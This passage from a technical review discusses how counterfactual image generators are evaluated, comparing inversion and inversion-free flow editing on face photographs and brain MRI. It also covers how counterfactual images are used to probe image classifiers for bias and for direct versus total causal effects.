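Improving one measurement often worsens another. Monteiro and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 42 layers of latent states on photographs of faces, then varied how many of those layers it kept from the original image. They measured effectiveness by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the images with an attribute and raises few false alarms. With all 42 layers kept, requesting no change still changed the image by 3.7, and F1 for smiling was 0.85. With 8 kept, the image changed by 20.9, and F1 rose to 0.93.

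The classifier that measures effectiveness can be biased by its training data. When the researchers linked colour to digit in the data, a classifier trained on that data recognised 90.7% of digits in unbiased images, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased data. Resampling the training data to weaken the link raised the biased classifier's accuracy to 96.7%. Even the biased classifiers ranked the generators in roughly the same order as the unbiased one.

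Melistas and colleagues consider the three laws necessary but not sufficient for a good image, so they also measure realism and minimality. Realism is measured with FID, a score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Minimality measures whether the image changes more than it has to. Because pixel differences are not very informative for complicated photographs, they also use LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a pretrained network responds to two images, with 0 meaning no difference.

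*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators on whole brain scans. A hierarchical autoencoder had a composition error of 0.000 and a reversibility error of 0.003. A simpler autoencoder produced blurry scans but came closest to the requested volumes. Its average error for the ventricles was 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.082 for the hierarchical one. All the training scans came from people aged 55 to 96. On scans of people aged 12 to 28, the simple autoencoder's error rose to 0.488, while the hierarchical one's stayed at 0.082.

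The near-perfect composition score may be partly due to arithmetic. Autoencoders that use the residuals of Pawlowski and colleagues add the difference between two predictions to the original image. If the attributes don't change, the predictions are identical and cancel, leaving the original image unchanged even if the predictions are poor.

All six generators also changed parts of the brain they should have left unchanged. Sun and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of current methods. But some changes in neighbouring regions may count as errors only because their causal graph has no arrows between brain regions, even though the regions share the space inside the skull.

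### Editing without inversion

Most methods find a latent state for the original image and generate a new image from it. Vishnubhatla and colleagues skip finding the latent state by using a technique from the image editor FlowEdit, but they still compute the new attributes from a causal graph.

The technique uses a flow model, a network trained on mixtures of images and noise. For an image x and random noise ε, the mixture at time t is

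$$s = (1 - t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

so t = 0 is the image and t = 1 is pure noise. The network V predicts the velocity from image to noise, given the mixture, the time and the attributes. Inversion follows these velocities from the image to noise using the original attributes, then back again using the new ones.

The inversion-free method starts with the original image and edits it gradually. Let z be the edited image so far. At each step, the method:

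1. mixes the original with random noise to get s;
2. shifts this mixture by the amount of editing so far, to get r = s + (z − x);
3. runs the network on r with the new attributes and on s with the original ones, and moves z by the difference.

With the difference averaged over several draws of noise, the rule is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[V(r, t, \mathrm{pa}^*) - V(s, t, \mathrm{pa})\big],$$

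run from high t down to 0.

Suppose an image is a single pixel. Its brightness averages 100 without some attribute and 120 with it, and both groups and the noise have a standard deviation of 10. The image of one person without the attribute has a brightness of 105. With a perfectly trained network and two steps, the difference in velocity is −20 at each step. Each step lowers t by 0.5, which adds 10 to the brightness, so it goes from 105 to 115 to 125.

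Now suppose we request no change. At the start, z equals x, so r equals s. The attributes are also the same, so the network receives identical inputs twice and the difference is zero. The image doesn't change at this step or any later one, so the brightness stays at exactly 105, even if the network is badly trained.

Inversion has no such guarantee, because it approximates a curved path with straight steps in each direction. The pixel comes back as 101.25 with two steps each way and as 104.6 with 32, and more steps bring it closer to 105.

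### Results on faces

Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,962 celebrity photographs, using the same frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3, for both. They reversed one attribute at a time in each photograph. The column for copying shows the score for an unedited photograph.

| Attribute | F1, copying | F1, inversion | F1, inversion-free | LPIPS, inversion | LPIPS, inversion-free |
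|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.142 | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.349 | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.050 | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.007 | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and sex, the methods were about equally effective, but the inversion-free images stayed much closer to the originals. For beards, inversion was clearly more effective.

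The inversion-free method failed on baldness. Its LPIPS of 0.049 is the lowest in the table, but only because it hardly changed the photographs, so Vishnubhatla and colleagues exclude this figure from their ranking. They suggest that baldness was too rare in the generator's training data for a prompt to produce it reliably. That can't be the whole explanation, since inversion reached an F1 of 0.405 with the same generator. *Causal-Adapter*, which trains extra parts on top of a frozen generator, did best on baldness, with an F1 of 0.497 and an LPIPS of 0.240.

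Realism scores, like distance scores, can be good even when a model largely fails to make the intended change. A hierarchical autoencoder had the best FID for changes of age, 2.2, but it had mostly altered the contrast. Its F1 was only 0.246, not far above the score for copying the original image.

LPIPS also combines the change made by the edit with any damage from reconstructing the image. Vishnubhatla and colleagues attribute most of the high distances for a simple autoencoder and an adversarial network to poor reconstruction. Rasal and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the edited image with the model's reconstruction instead of the original.

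Inversion lost its advantage on beards and baldness when Vishnubhatla and colleagues used a smaller generator that they trained from scratch on the face photographs. When both methods ran the network 512 times per image, the inversion-free method had the higher F1 for all four attributes, including 0.724 against 0.698 for baldness. Its images also stayed closer to the originals for every attribute except baldness, where the distances were almost equal. The choice of generator therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method.

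This smaller generator often produced similar faces whatever photograph it started from, and neither effectiveness nor distance revealed this. The faces had the requested attribute, so they passed the classifier. LPIPS compares each output only with its own original, and a generic face was about as far from the original as a proper edit of that person. For baldness, both methods had distances of about 0.43, close to the 0.517 for images generated without the original.

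Comparing the outputs for different people would reveal the fault. Making a change and then undoing it should also reveal it, because the model can't recover many different faces from a single stock face.

### Results on brain scans

The third comparison used 273 images, three slices from each of 91 people. Vishnubhatla and colleagues tried to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile with each method, again using the same frozen generator for both.

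| Measurement | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ventricle volume | 41.5 ml | 23.6 ml |
| Share of the requested increase | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS with no edit | 0.0508 | 0.0223 |
| Median LPIPS after the edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS after the edit and its reversal | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion came much closer to the requested volume but was far worse at returning to the original. Vishnubhatla and colleagues present the reversal result as a consequence of their proof that the inversion-free method returns the original when nothing changes, but the proof doesn't really cover this test. To undo the edit, the method has to start from a scan with large ventricles and shrink them, so the two sets of attributes differ and the velocities need not cancel.

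The inversion-free method also had less to undo because it had made a smaller edit, but this can't explain the whole gap. The inversion images were much further from the originals after the reversal (0.4345) than they typically were after the edit alone (0.149), so trying to undo the edit seems to have increased that distance.

An output counted as unstable if its LPIPS after the edit was above 0.30. A fixed cutoff favours the method that makes smaller edits. With a cutoff of three times each method's median, inversion still had 9 unstable outputs and the inversion-free method had none.

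A researcher who needs to see the full effect of enlarged ventricles might therefore choose inversion and discard the unstable images. The inversion-free method is better for keeping the rest of the brain the same, but it produces only about half of the requested change in the ventricles.

### What attribute scores leave out

Suppose two methods each produce a scan for our 60-year-old patient, and both scans show a brain volume of 1,050 ml and ventricles of 44 ml. One shows her own brain, altered as requested, and the other shows the brain of a different 60-year-old woman with the same volumes. Software that estimates age, sex and the two volumes from a scan will give the same results for both.

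Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove this in general. If two methods always produce the requested attributes, any score calculated only from the attributes of the original and new images must be the same for both. In practice, methods deliver only part of what researchers request, so the effectiveness scores above differ. Those differences measure how far each method fell short of the request, and they can't be used to tell which method shows the right person.

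Effectiveness can't detect a wrong causal graph either, because the requested values come from the graph. If the graph led to the wrong ventricle volume, a generator that rendered that volume perfectly would still get a perfect score.

### Data with known answers

When researchers write the equations themselves, they can measure the error directly, as Pawlowski and colleagues did with handwritten digits. They can use tests like this to refute a general claim about a method, find mistakes in a program and see which assumptions matter.

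Tests on synthetic images can't show that a method will work on real images, because the researchers choose the mechanism that generates the images, and it may happen to suit the method. For example, the ellipse task suited the optimal-transport flow.

Artificial data can also make the task too easy. Monteiro and colleagues used a set of 480,000 computer-drawn images in which six attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object, determine every pixel. The abduction step therefore has nothing to infer, and a method can ignore the original image and still be right. Their autoencoder's composition error, measured by repeatedly requesting no change, was 1.62 after both one round and ten rounds.

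For chest X-rays, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had to test against the three laws again. They had the model change a patient's recorded race, then checked how well a classifier could recognise the new race in the resulting image. With their flow, the classifier's AUC was within 0.1 percentage points of its value on real X-rays. With an earlier model, the gap was 8.6 points.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) scores predicted driving videos in cases where the true counterfactual is available. Let P be the true video of what would have happened if some event had occurred, and U the video without the event. The score first measures how much more a prediction Ŷ resembles P than U:

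$$\Delta(\hat{Y}) = s(\hat{Y}, P) - s(\hat{Y}, U),$$

where s is the similarity between two videos. It then rescales the result so that U scores 0 and P scores 1:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\Delta(\hat{Y}) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}.$$

Suppose P and U have a similarity of 0.7, and a prediction has a similarity of 0.9 to P and 0.8 to U. Then Δ is 0.1 for the prediction, 0.3 for P and −0.3 for U, so the recovered fraction is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A method that returned the video without the event would score 0, even though that video has a similarity of 0.7 to the right answer.

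## Counterfactual images as tests of an image classifier

Once we have a counterfactual image x\*, we can run a classifier f on it and compare the score with that of the original image. This combines the two kinds of causal model, since an attribute graph and an image mechanism produce x\*, and f computes the scores. We have the weights of f, so all the uncertainty is in x\*.

For one image, the effect of the change on the classifier is

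$$f(x^*) - f(x).$$

Goyal and colleagues use an autoencoder to measure how a concept affects a classifier's score, both for a single photograph and on average. They encode a photograph, change one concept, decode the result and compare the scores. They can then average the effect over any set of photographs, such as those the classifier gets wrong. To get only an overall average, they can skip the encoder and generate pairs of images that share a latent state and differ in the concept.

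### Total and held-fixed effects

Our 60-year-old patient has a brain volume of 1,150 ml and ventricles of 40 ml. If her brain volume had been 1,050 ml, her ventricles would have grown to 44 ml. Suppose a classifier scores scans for dementia, and its score for scans like hers follows the formula

$$f = 0.40 + 0.0005\,(b - 1150) + 0.05\,(v - 40).$$

Larger ventricles raise the score. A smaller brain lowers it slightly, perhaps because the small brains in the training data mostly belonged to small, healthy people.

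| Scan | Brain volume | Ventricles | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,150 | 40 | 0.40 | |
| Smaller brain, ventricles respond | 1,050 | 44 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Smaller brain, ventricles held fixed | 1,050 | 40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Same brain volume, larger ventricles | 1,150 | 44 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

The total effect of the smaller brain is +0.15, and the direct effect, with the ventricles held fixed, is −0.05. The last row gives the indirect effect, through the ventricles alone. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they may not in a real classifier, where the effect of one attribute can depend on the value of another.

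Researchers disagree about whether to include the downstream effects of changing an attribute. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, holds everything else constant, an approach modelled on a well-known experiment in which faculty members favoured a job applicant named John over one named Jennifer with an identical résumé. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, argue that an analysis of bias should include downstream changes. For example, if age affects organ size, an older patient with unchanged organs is unrealistic.

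Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculated both effects for classifiers of celebrity photographs, measuring each as the probability that a change would flip the classifier's decision. In their causal graph, age affects grey hair and glasses. They generated four older versions of one photograph of a young woman. The classifier still labelled the version with neither grey hair nor glasses "young", but labelled the other three "old". The probability of a flip was therefore 0 with hair and glasses held fixed, and 0.121 when both could respond to age.

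The figure of 0.121 depends as much on the causal model of the world as on the classifier. In the equations that Bjøru and colleagues fitted to the celebrity photographs, only about 7% of women who are not grey-haired when young would be grey-haired when old. With equations for a more typical population, the same classifier would change its prediction more often.

The two effects were closer on average. Making young-looking people look old flipped the age classifier's decision with probability 0.972 in total and 0.966 with the other attributes held fixed. Adding makeup to young women whom another classifier had labelled unattractive flipped that classifier's decision with probability 0.410 in total and 0.353 with the other attributes held fixed.

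Bjøru and colleagues argue that the total effect is the more consistent measure because it doesn't depend on how detailed the graph is. If the graph contains only age, the whole effect of age is direct. Adding grey hair and glasses makes part of it indirect, and if the graph contained every visible feature, age would have no direct effect. This is a good argument when the added equations are correct. But the total effect requires an equation for every feature downstream of age, while the direct effect avoids this by holding those features fixed.

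### The smallest change that flips a decision

In machine learning, a "counterfactual explanation" usually means the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's decision. Suppose our classifier reports dementia at scores of 0.5 or above. Our patient's scan scores 0.4, and enlarging the ventricles by 2 ml would be enough to change the decision. This doesn't tell us what the classifier would have reported if her brain had been smaller.

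Finding the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's output requires no causal model of how the image arose. It changes only the classifier's input, so in the network's own causal model it resembles a backtracking counterfactual. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a brain scan with a tumour that a classifier has missed. The method finds an approximately minimal change, to as few pixels as possible, that would make the classifier report a tumour. It treats the pixels as causally independent inputs to the classifier.

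Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, warn that such a search can also change features that only make the real cause more likely, and people may mistake these features for the reason behind the decision. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) notes that when people want to act on an explanation, a causal model can also help ensure that it suggests changes a person could make.

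### Finding what a classifier relies on

Parafita and Vitrià considered the image generators of 2019 inadequate, so they used the computer-drawn scenes that Monteiro and colleagues later used. The scenes cover every combination of six factors, so Parafita and Vitrià could look up each counterfactual image instead of generating it. They invented a label, "type", that influenced the colour of the floor. The colour of the wall was correlated with type only because they had discarded scenes that were too dark or too bright.

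They then studied one scene whose type a classifier had got wrong. For each possible value of each factor, they generated 100 counterfactual scenes and averaged the classifier's scores. Only changing the floor colour made the average score favour the correct type. The floor colour was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier would have been right if the floor colour had been between 0.6 and 0.9.

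Parafita and Vitrià skipped abduction and drew new values for everything downstream of the change. They reasoned that the noise in their model was only a device for sampling, and that a different sampling rule could change the counterfactual, as with the two programs that choose between "Paris" and "Rome". Their results therefore describe what would typically follow from a change rather than what would have happened in a particular scene.

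Dash and colleagues followed all three of Pearl's steps to generate counterfactual faces. They found that an attractiveness classifier was biased with respect to skin and hair colour, but not wearing a necklace. They also used these faces in further training to remove the bias.

Methods that don't alter the image can give very different results from counterfactual images. Among women whom the classifier in Bjøru and colleagues' study had labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 out of 1, but generating arched eyebrows changed the decision with probability only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts inflated the TCAV score. The measures also differ because TCAV counts how often a slight push towards a concept raises the classifier's score, however little, not how often the decision changes.

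Shukla's thesis includes CAVLI, a method that could help show whether a classifier recognises a cow by its body or by the grass behind it. CAVLI divides the picture into patches, finds those most associated with grass and those most involved in the decision, and measures how much the two sets overlap. A large overlap suggests that the grass matters, but we would need a picture of the same cow without grass to find out what the classifier's score would have been.

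At Columbia University's Causal AI Laboratory, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, developed a counterfactual version of Shapley values. For a set of attributes Z, they compare the actual output with

$$Y_{Z = z'}(u),$$

where z′ contains the values of Z in another case drawn at random, and u is the exogenous state of the observed case. An attribute's credit is the difference it makes when added to such a set, averaged over all the orders in which attributes could be added.

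The test images were coloured digits in which every zero was white, so changing a zero's hue had no effect. One classifier used colour, and the other converted each image to greyscale first. Shapley values based on association were the same for both classifiers. Those based on interventions differed between the classifiers but assigned some importance to hue even for white zeros. The counterfactual version gave a range of values for each image, and for white zeros this range always included 0.

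A second test used two classifiers that judged whether a person's mouth was open. Lee and colleagues trained one on ordinary data and the other on data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. In photographs where only the ordinary classifier should have relied on the smile, the two classifiers' counterfactual values differed by more than chance could plausibly explain. The other versions generally failed to distinguish the two classifiers. The expected answers are less certain here than for the digits, because reweighting may not completely stop a classifier from using smiles.

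### Predictors designed for counterfactual questions

In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) study which predictors can be used to answer counterfactual questions from observational data. They call a class of predictors causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that fit the same data give the same answer. They prove that predictors that take the image itself as input never meet this condition. Predictors that take concepts as input meet it only if they use no concept causally affected by the one being changed.

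For example, suppose a predictor labels people attractive if they are smiling or have high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. High cheekbones appear in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of other faces. A smiling person with high cheekbones would keep the label without the smile only if their cheekbones still looked high. Hwang and colleagues construct two models that fit the data but give different probabilities of this. Their paper lists the probabilities as 0.2 and 0.5, although its equations give 0.3 for the first.

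Both models use the same rule for the predictor, so the uncertainty is about the face. The same is true for an image classifier whose weights we have.

If a predictor uses only smiling and gender, the total and held-fixed effects of smiling are equal, and we don't need to know what would have happened to the cheekbones. But leaving out concepts can reduce accuracy. Hwang and colleagues demonstrated this with 60,000 images of digits, in which the digit affected whether a bar appeared at the top. The predictor that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were badly wrong. When the predictor didn't use the bar, accuracy fell and the estimates matched the true answers.

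The celebrity photographs had no true answers to check against. The evidence there is that smiling consistently raised the predicted attractiveness. This fits common sense, but fitting common sense is a weak test of a method meant to reveal what a predictor does. The approach also requires building a new predictor, so it doesn't explain an existing image classifier.

### Other reasons for a changed score

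A different score for x\* doesn't prove that the classifier responded to the attribute we meant to change.

| Possible cause | Example in a brain scan | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The intended attribute | The brain is smaller | |
| A generator artefact | The new scan is blurred | Compare with a null edit |
| A correlated attribute | The contrast has changed too | Measure the other attributes, or ask people to check them |
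| A wrong graph | The ventricles grew but should have shrunk | Repeat with other plausible graphs and equations |

A null edit, which requests no change as in the composition test, can correct for artefacts introduced by editing. Suppose editing blurs the scan, and the blur raises the classifier's score by 0.06. The counterfactual scan then scores 0.61 instead of 0.55, so the total effect appears to be 0.21 when compared with the original scan's score of 0.40. The null edit has the same blur and scores 0.46, and subtracting this from 0.61 gives the correct effect of 0.15.

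Dash and colleagues use this control, comparing each counterfactual face with a reconstruction of the original. Rasal and colleagues do the same when they measure changes to the image itself. Bjøru and colleagues instead compare the counterfactual with the original photograph, although they acknowledge that their generator can change a person's apparent age unintentionally. The generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so someone near the boundary may look younger in the counterfactual even when the label stays the same, a change that a null edit would reveal.

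Null edits can't detect artefacts that appear only when an attribute changes. In Bjøru and colleagues' study, grey hair flipped the decision from "young" to "old" with probability 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, but the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality. Null edits are also useless for methods that automatically return the original when nothing changes, such as inversion-free editing. In those cases, changing an attribute that should be irrelevant is more informative. The necklace edit in Dash and colleagues' study is an example, since an artefact common to all edits would probably have affected its result too.

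*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chest X-ray classifiers change their diagnoses when a generator changes the patient's self-reported race. To check for artefacts, Ma and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real X-rays from generated ones. Its AUC was 0.51 to 0.52 for null edits, close to guessing, and 0.54 to 0.58 when the race had changed. They attribute the increase to traces of the original race, but artefacts specific to those edits could also explain it.

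On simulated data with known answers, the test flagged 96.1% of biased classifiers and 22.0% of those with little or no bias. The rates on real X-rays were similar, at about 96% and 15%. However, the measure of bias for the X-rays relied on latent states from the same generator as the test, so the X-ray rates mainly show that the method is internally consistent.

Generators can change correlated attributes together, as when adding a smile removed a person's glasses. If the classifier learned from the same data, it may rely on the same correlation, and we would attribute a change in its output to the wrong attribute. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), five people checked whether faces edited to change the person's sex showed that change and kept other attributes, such as blond or grey hair, the same. The final set contained 720 pairs from one collection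 and 632 from another. People can catch obvious mistakes this way, but a classifier may respond to differences they can't see.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked the joined model against real data. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on X-rays from one of two groups of scanners. They then tested each classifier on real X-rays from the other group, matched for age and disease, and on counterfactual versions of X-rays from its own group. The changes in performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93. With sharpening, the best of the simple image alterations, the correlation was 0.30.

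The correlation of 0.93 partly reflects a large difference between two groups of scanners. Performance fell on one group and rose on the other, so predicting those two directions correctly is enough to produce a high correlation. The rank correlation was 0.49, against 0.13 for sharpening. In mammography the ordinary correlation was 0.69, and the counterfactual images underestimated how much performance would fall. Agreement between averages also doesn't show that any single patient's counterfactual is right, since a generator could alter individual anatomy and still predict the average change.

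Counterfactual answers can be wrong if the causal graph or its equations are wrong. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help choose the direction of the arrows in their graph, and they concede that one arrow, from gender to smiling, may reflect how the photographs were selected. For each query, they also calculated the range of answers given by all the equations that fit the data. The range for makeup was 0.401 to 0.442, so the choice of equations mattered little for that query, but the calculation still assumes that the graph is right.

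In the brain example, the choice matters much more. With the alternative equation, in which larger brains have larger ventricles, our patient's ventricles would shrink to 36 ml and her dementia score would fall to 0.15. The total effect would then be −0.25 instead of +0.15, while the held-fixed effect would still be −0.05. A null edit would look the same under both equations. To choose between them, we need evidence about how ventricles change when a brain shrinks, such as repeated scans of the same people.
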